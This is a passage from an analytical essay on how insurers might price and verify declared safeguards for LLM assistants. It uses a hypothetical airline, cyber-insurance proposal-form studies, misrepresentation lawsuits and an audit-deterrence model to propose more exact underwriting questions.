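Insurers should consider exposure before safeguards when setting prices. If size explains most of the variation in cyber losses, the airline's 100,000 conversations a month and its power to pay refunds may predict its claims better than a list of its safeguards. The strong results for reducing the attack surface also make action limits look promising, since both remove things that could go wrong. This is only an analogy, so the 5.58 figure should not be applied to action limits.

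The searchlight effect could be worse for LLMs. Researchers can easily learn from telemetry whether a filter is on and how many replies it blocks, so they will probably study filters first. Finding out whether an employee read a refund request before approving it takes much more work. If the first ten studies are all about filters, insurers may start to require filters and neglect staff review only because filters have been studied more.

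An outsider can learn more from a public assistant than from a scan of a company's network. A scan might find a weakness, but the person running it usually doesn't have permission to exploit it. Anyone can ask an airline's assistant about hotel bills and compare the answer with the airline's policy, which tests the behaviour that leads to claims.

Evidence from cyber insurance is least useful for LLM losses that involve no attacker. Criminals look for companies without multi-factor authentication and change their methods when a control stops them. An airline's chatbot can invent a refund rule without anyone targeting the airline or adapting to its controls. A safeguard against such mistakes won't shift them to another airline, and it may stay effective for longer, at least until somebody changes the model. But a study of individual policyholders in a quiet year would not reveal the risk of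 a bad update to a model that many of them share.

AI systems still need ordinary security, because output filters can't fix weak logins. CSO Online's *AI use is changing how much companies pay for cyber insurance* (2026) describes McHire, the AI recruitment system used by McDonald's. In 2025, security researchers got into it through an account that had no MFA and used "123456" as both username and password. The flaw could have exposed the data of about 64 million applicants. A cyber insurer's usual requirements would have addressed it.

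No published claims data yet appear to link an LLM safeguard to losses. Most policies that name AI are less than two years old, and under silent cover a claim may never be recorded as an AI loss. Pain and Romanosky note that insurers in the late 1800s took years to discover that sprinklers reduced fire claims and to offer discounts for them. The link may be harder to establish for LLM safeguards, because LLM systems change much faster than buildings do.

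An insurer would also have few claims to study. With 500 AI policies and a 2% claim rate, it would see ten a year. To detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%, it would need about 22,000 policy-years, or more than four decades at that size. Insurers could detect the fall sooner by pooling their claims, but only if they all recorded the same details from the start, including the share of traffic each safeguard covered and how well it did in its last test.

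## What to do about safeguards that can only be declared

Insurers may need years of claims data to price LLM safeguards well, but an underwriter has to decide now whether to insure the invented airline. That decision depends partly on statements that nobody can check in advance. The airline may promise to keep its filter on until next December, or state that staff read every refund request before approving it. The underwriter can still use the contract to set out what happens if a statement turns out to be false.

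### How cyber underwriters collect information

Panda, Woods and colleagues (2019), in *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts*, interviewed nine UK cyber underwriters. Eight used forms that applicants fill in themselves, seven telephoned applicants, three used external audits and one used on-site audits.

For a small company, the form may be all the insurer sees. Nurse, Axon and colleagues (2020), in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*, held a focus group with 12 insurance professionals, who explained that small applicants are too numerous to assess in detail and that close scrutiny may put them off buying. A member of a claims team said that too many questions are a burden, but "if you don't ask enough questions it comes back to bite you".

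*Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2017) examined what 24 UK and US forms from 2008 to 2016 cover and leave out. Twenty-three had a question about malware protection, but none had one about an inventory of devices or software, which is first on a leading list of critical controls. Fourteen covered weekly backups, but only five covered whether the company tests restoring its data from them.

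In *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice*, Adriko and Nurse (2024) repeated the exercise with 68 forms from the UK, the US and Australia. The average form had 26 security questions, though some had fewer than five and one had 168. They found nothing about recovery on 96% of the forms, but they counted questions about backups as protection rather than recovery. It is more worrying that, although many insurers asked whether a company had a system for detecting intruders, none asked in any detail how it worked. Insurers may have asked more in interviews, which neither study covered.

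A yes-or-no question also stops being useful once almost everyone answers yes. In *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind*, Hinton (2026) reports that 90% to 100% of organisations using Marsh's application tool now say they have MFA. One manufacturer could truthfully have answered yes to the standard MFA question, because it required MFA on every account, but it accepted codes sent by text message. An attacker got into the finance chief's account anyway, and the company lost £150,000.

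### Contract terms that can replace a check

An insurer has several ways to deal with a statement it cannot confirm before the policy starts.

| Tool | At the invented airline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that can void the policy | The airline declares that staff approve every refund above $200, and the insurer can cancel the policy from its first day if this was false | The insurer has to prove that the statement was false and that it mattered |
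| Condition at the time of loss | The filter must have been running on the channel where the loss began | A short, innocent outage can cost the airline its cover |
| Lower payment limit | The policy pays up to $1 million, but only $100,000 for promises the assistant invents | A careful airline gets less cover too |
| Discount | The airline pays 10% less if it declares weekly reviews of conversations | It rewards lying unless somebody checks |
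| Audit after a claim | The insurer examines the records before it pays | It costs money and delays payment |

Policy conditions can be very broad. The law firm Wiggin and Dana quotes a policy that the insurer Columbia Casualty sold to Cottage Health, a Californian hospital group. It excluded losses involving any failure "to continuously implement the procedures and risk controls identified in the Insured's application". Under that wording, an airline that declared a filter could lose its cover for any loss connected with an hour when the filter was down.

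Cottage Health suffered a breach of about 32,500 medical records in 2013, which led to a $4.1 million settlement. Its insurer, Columbia, sued to avoid paying. A federal court dismissed the case in 2015 because the policy required the two sides to try mediation first, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Business Insurance (2015) reports that the court did not rule on whether Columbia could rely on its exclusion for poor security practices.

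A lower payment limit avoids the all-or-nothing result, but the two sides may then argue over which limit applies. *Luxury dealer sues At-Bay over $4M ransomware coverage gap* (Romero, 2026) describes a car dealer that accuses its cyber insurer of putting a loss in a category with a $1 million limit rather than a $5 million limit. That dispute isn't about a declared safeguard, but the airline could have the same argument over whether the assistant had "invented" a promise or repeated an outdated page.

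### Travelers v. International Control Services

A well-known case of an allegedly false declaration about a security control involves International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. In December 2020, attackers got into its systems with an administrator's username and password. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that ICS told the insurer Travelers about the attack when it applied for cyber cover, and said it had since improved its security.

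In March 2022 the president of ICS signed the application and a separate form that JD Supra (2022) calls a "Multi-Factor Authentication Attestation". The $1 million policy (Reed Smith, 2022) began on 4 April, and ransomware hit ICS in May. Travelers investigated, refused to pay and, on 6 July, asked a federal court to cancel the policy. Its complaint alleged that ICS "only used MFA to protect its firewall" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

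The case ended within two months. On 26 August the two sides jointly asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception" (filing quoted in Insurance Journal, 2022). ICS gave up cover for all past, present and future claims, and each side paid its own costs.

Because ICS agreed to this, no court had to decide whether its statement was false or whether it had misunderstood the form. The case is still an example of a declaration that an investigator could test. According to the law firm Miller Nash, the MFA statements were detailed, so Travelers could compare them with what it found on the company's server. If the form had asked only "Do you use MFA?", ICS could have pointed to its firewall and said yes.

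Another insurer, Union Mutual, lost in court because its question was vague. Fred and Ann Lee stated on a property insurance form that their New York building had two apartments. Union Mutual counted the finished basement as a third, refused their claim and cancelled the policy. A federal appeals court sided with the Lees in 2023, Insurance Journal (2023) reports. The form did not define "apartment units", and a reasonable person could have left out a basement that the owners used for storage. An insurer can't base a claim of misrepresentation on the answer to an ambiguous question.

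In July 2026 Union Mutual won a similar case against an owner who had also listed two apartments instead of three. Santiago (2026), in *Union Mutual voids two policies over wrong apartment count*, attributes the result to the insurer's guidelines and a sworn statement from its underwriter, which showed that it would have charged more for a third unit.

To rely on a declaration about an LLM, at least in New York, an insurer would need to have asked a clear question and to have written evidence that a different answer would have changed its terms. It may not have that evidence, since Panda and colleagues found that individual underwriters set discounts for security controls case by case.

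### When lying pays

Panda and colleagues also modelled the decision to lie as a game. In their model, a company can claim a discount for a security control whether or not it has the control, and the insurer grants the discount without checking. If a breach follows, the insurer decides whether to audit the company before paying. An audit always reveals a lie, and the insurer pays nothing if it finds one.

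The figures come from US data. An information company with $40 million in revenue has a 1.5% chance of a breach each year, and the median loss is $170,000. Its premium is $3,630, and the discount can reach 25%, or about $908.

Suppose the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average gain or loss. If it lies, it can expect to lose:

*chance of a breach* × *chance of an audit* × *loss*

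If an audit is certain, that comes to 0.015 × 1 × $170,000, or $2,550 a year. Any discount larger than $2,550 would make lying pay even then. The $908 discount is well below that, so certain audits would be enough to deter the company. Less frequent audits might not be:

| Chance of an audit after a breach | Expected loss from lying | Result of lying for a $908 discount |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2,550 | Loses $1,642 |
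| 50% | $1,275 | Loses $367 |
| 36% | $918 | Roughly breaks even |
| 10% | $255 | Gains $653 |

With a 5% discount, worth about $182, the insurer would need to audit only about 7% of breaches. Smaller discounts therefore need less policing.

In the model, each audit costs the insurer between $5,000 and $100,000. On a $170,000 claim, the cheapest audit is worth its cost only if the chance that the company lied is above 3%, and the most expensive only if that chance is above 59%. An insurer that thinks nearly all its policyholders are honest will never audit, so any of them can lie without being caught. If lying is common enough to make audits worthwhile, the model predicts that some companies without the control will lie and the insurer will audit some claims.

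The model probably understates the value of an audit, because it treats companies that suffer a breach as typical of all policyholders. Panda and colleagues assume elsewhere that a firewall cuts losses by 80%. If so, and 10% of policyholders lie about having one, the liars will suffer about 36% of the breaches. An audit would then save the insurer about $61,000 on average, instead of $17,000.

The risk-neutral calculation also leaves out several things:

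- Companies buy insurance because they dislike risk. A risk-neutral company would not pay $3,630 to avoid an average loss of $2,550. A real one would fear an unpaid $170,000 bill more than the calculation implies, so fewer audits might deter it.
- The $170,000 is a median. A few breaches cost far more, so a liar's average loss is probably higher.
- An audit can miss a lie, and a court can reject the insurer's case, as in the Lees' dispute. Both make lying safer.
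- A manager who wrongly believes that the control is in place can't be deterred.
- If the insurer refuses cover to companies without the control, a liar gains the whole policy rather than a discount.

An insurer with thousands of policyholders can also commit in the policy to auditing, say, four claims in ten, chosen at random, even when a particular audit isn't worth its cost. The model, which covers a single claim, does not allow for such a commitment.

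### Declarations about an LLM

Suppose the invented airline has a 5% chance each year of a $100,000 claim over its assistant, and gets a $3,000 discount for declaring that staff review 200 random conversations a week. If the insurer audited every such claim, a false declaration would cost the airline an average of $5,000 a year, so lying pays if the insurer audits fewer than 60% of them.

Many LLM losses will be too small to justify an audit. Nobody would spend $5,000 investigating a claim the size of Air Canada's, which was CAD 812. But if the log already contains the filter's result for each reply and the name of each reviewer, an adjuster could check a declaration in about an hour. An underwriter who plans to rely on declarations should therefore insist that the insured keep the records needed to check them after a loss.

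Some statements would be much easier to test than others:

| The airline's statement | Evidence after a loss | Could the insurer show that it was false? |
|---|---|---|
| "Staff approve every refund above $200" | Payment and approval records | Yes |
| "We keep every conversation for 24 months" | The record of the disputed conversation | Yes |
| "The filter checks replies in the app" | The filter's result for the disputed reply | Yes, if the airline logs it |
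| "Staff review 200 random conversations a week" | Review records | Only if staff did not open them |
| "We have shown you every red-teaming report" | Payments to testing firms | Only if another report turns up |
| "We follow industry best practice" | None | No |

The last statement is too vague to be false. The airline could defend it by pointing to any safeguard it had, much as the Lees could defend their count of apartments. "Robust guardrails" and "appropriate human oversight" have the same problem. An underwriter should give no discount for any of these phrases.

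A promise about the future works better as a condition than as a statement. Nobody can know in January whether the filter will be on in October, but if a customer complains about an October reply, the log can show whether the filter checked it.

### Two questions rewritten

"Do you use guardrails?" is a poor question because a guardrail could be an output filter, a refund ceiling or a sentence in the standing instructions. If the underwriter wants to know about the filter, the form could ask:

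- Which program checks the assistant's replies before customers see them, and at what threshold does it block them?
- What share of last month's replies did it check on the website and in the app, in each language?
- In the latest test, how many harmful replies did it catch, out of how many, and who chose them?
- Where do you record these results, and for how long?

The airline might answer that the filter checked 80% of November's replies, all of them in English. An auditor can count the replies in the log, and the underwriter learns before a claim arrives that the other 20% were not checked.

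"Is there human oversight?" could mean anything from an employee approving each refund to a manager glancing at a monthly chart. The form could ask instead:

- Which actions can the assistant not complete until an employee approves them?
- How many of these requests did staff decide last month, and how many did they reject?
- If you have tested staff with deliberate errors, how many did they catch, and out of how many?
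- How many finished conversations did staff read last month, and how did they choose them?
- When customers asked for a person last month, what share heard from an employee within an hour?

Exact questions can also produce misleading answers. The professionals in Nurse and colleagues' focus group criticised the question "Do you perform penetration tests on a quarterly basis?", because a company that tests every month may have to answer no. Changing the wording to "at least quarterly" would fix this. The airline should likewise be able to declare that the filter checks at least 99% of replies each month. If the form accepts only "all replies", a single server fault would make an honest answer false.

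These rewrites turn two questions into nine, which would be too many for a café with a booking chatbot. It makes sense for the insurer to ask for detail only where the answer would change the price or the terms. In New York, it would struggle to void a policy over any other answer.

It is hard to tell whether insurers already ask questions like these about AI. Leung and colleagues note that signed policy wordings are generally not public, and no AI application form comparable to the 68 cyber forms appears to be public either. Beazley requires answers about AI governance, but questions on that subject could as easily be vague as exact. Two products rely less on declarations, because AIUC requires an audit and Munich Re's aiSure pays according to a model's measured performance. Before signing any other policy, a buyer should ask which answers can void it.

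### Honest buyers who get an answer wrong

Strict insurance terms can leave honest companies without cover. Miller Nash argues that as forms become more complex, insurers find more grounds to deny claims. In New York, an insurer can cancel a policy over an important misstatement "even if innocent or unintentional", according to New York Appellate Digest. Adriko and Nurse cite a related worry that mandatory controls will put cyber insurance out of reach for many businesses.

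This objection is stronger for LLMs than for most insured property, because a change by the model provider could make an airline's answer about its assistant false without the airline noticing. A building's owner would usually notice an added apartment.

Insurers can reply that some penalty is necessary, since otherwise careful companies pay for those that lie. Panda and colleagues cite an earlier model in which dishonest policyholders could evade all monitoring, and no cyber insurance market could survive. That justifies a penalty, but not cancelling the whole policy over an honest mistake.

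A milder option is to reduce the payment in proportion to the missing premium. If the airline paid a premium of $15,000 and a correct answer would have raised it to $20,000, the insurer would pay 75% of the claim. The UK's Insurance Act 2015 allows roughly this for mistakes that are neither deliberate nor reckless.

However, the milder penalty would not deter liars. In the audit game, a company that lied to get the 25% discount would still receive 75% of its $170,000 after an audit. Its expected loss from lying would fall from $2,550 to about $638, less than the $908 discount, so the company would profit from lying even if an audit were certain. Insurers therefore need to keep the harsher penalty for deliberate lies and accept that they will sometimes fail to prove that a lie was deliberate.

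Other terms protect honest buyers and weaken deterrence less. The policy can allow the insurer to deny a claim only when the false answer is linked to the loss, so that a mistake about French replies doesn't block a claim over an English one. It can also give the airline 30 days to report a change in its system without penalty.

The form should also accept "we don't know" as an answer. A manager who has never measured the filter's catch rate could then pay a slightly higher premium instead of guessing, and the underwriter would know what to test first.
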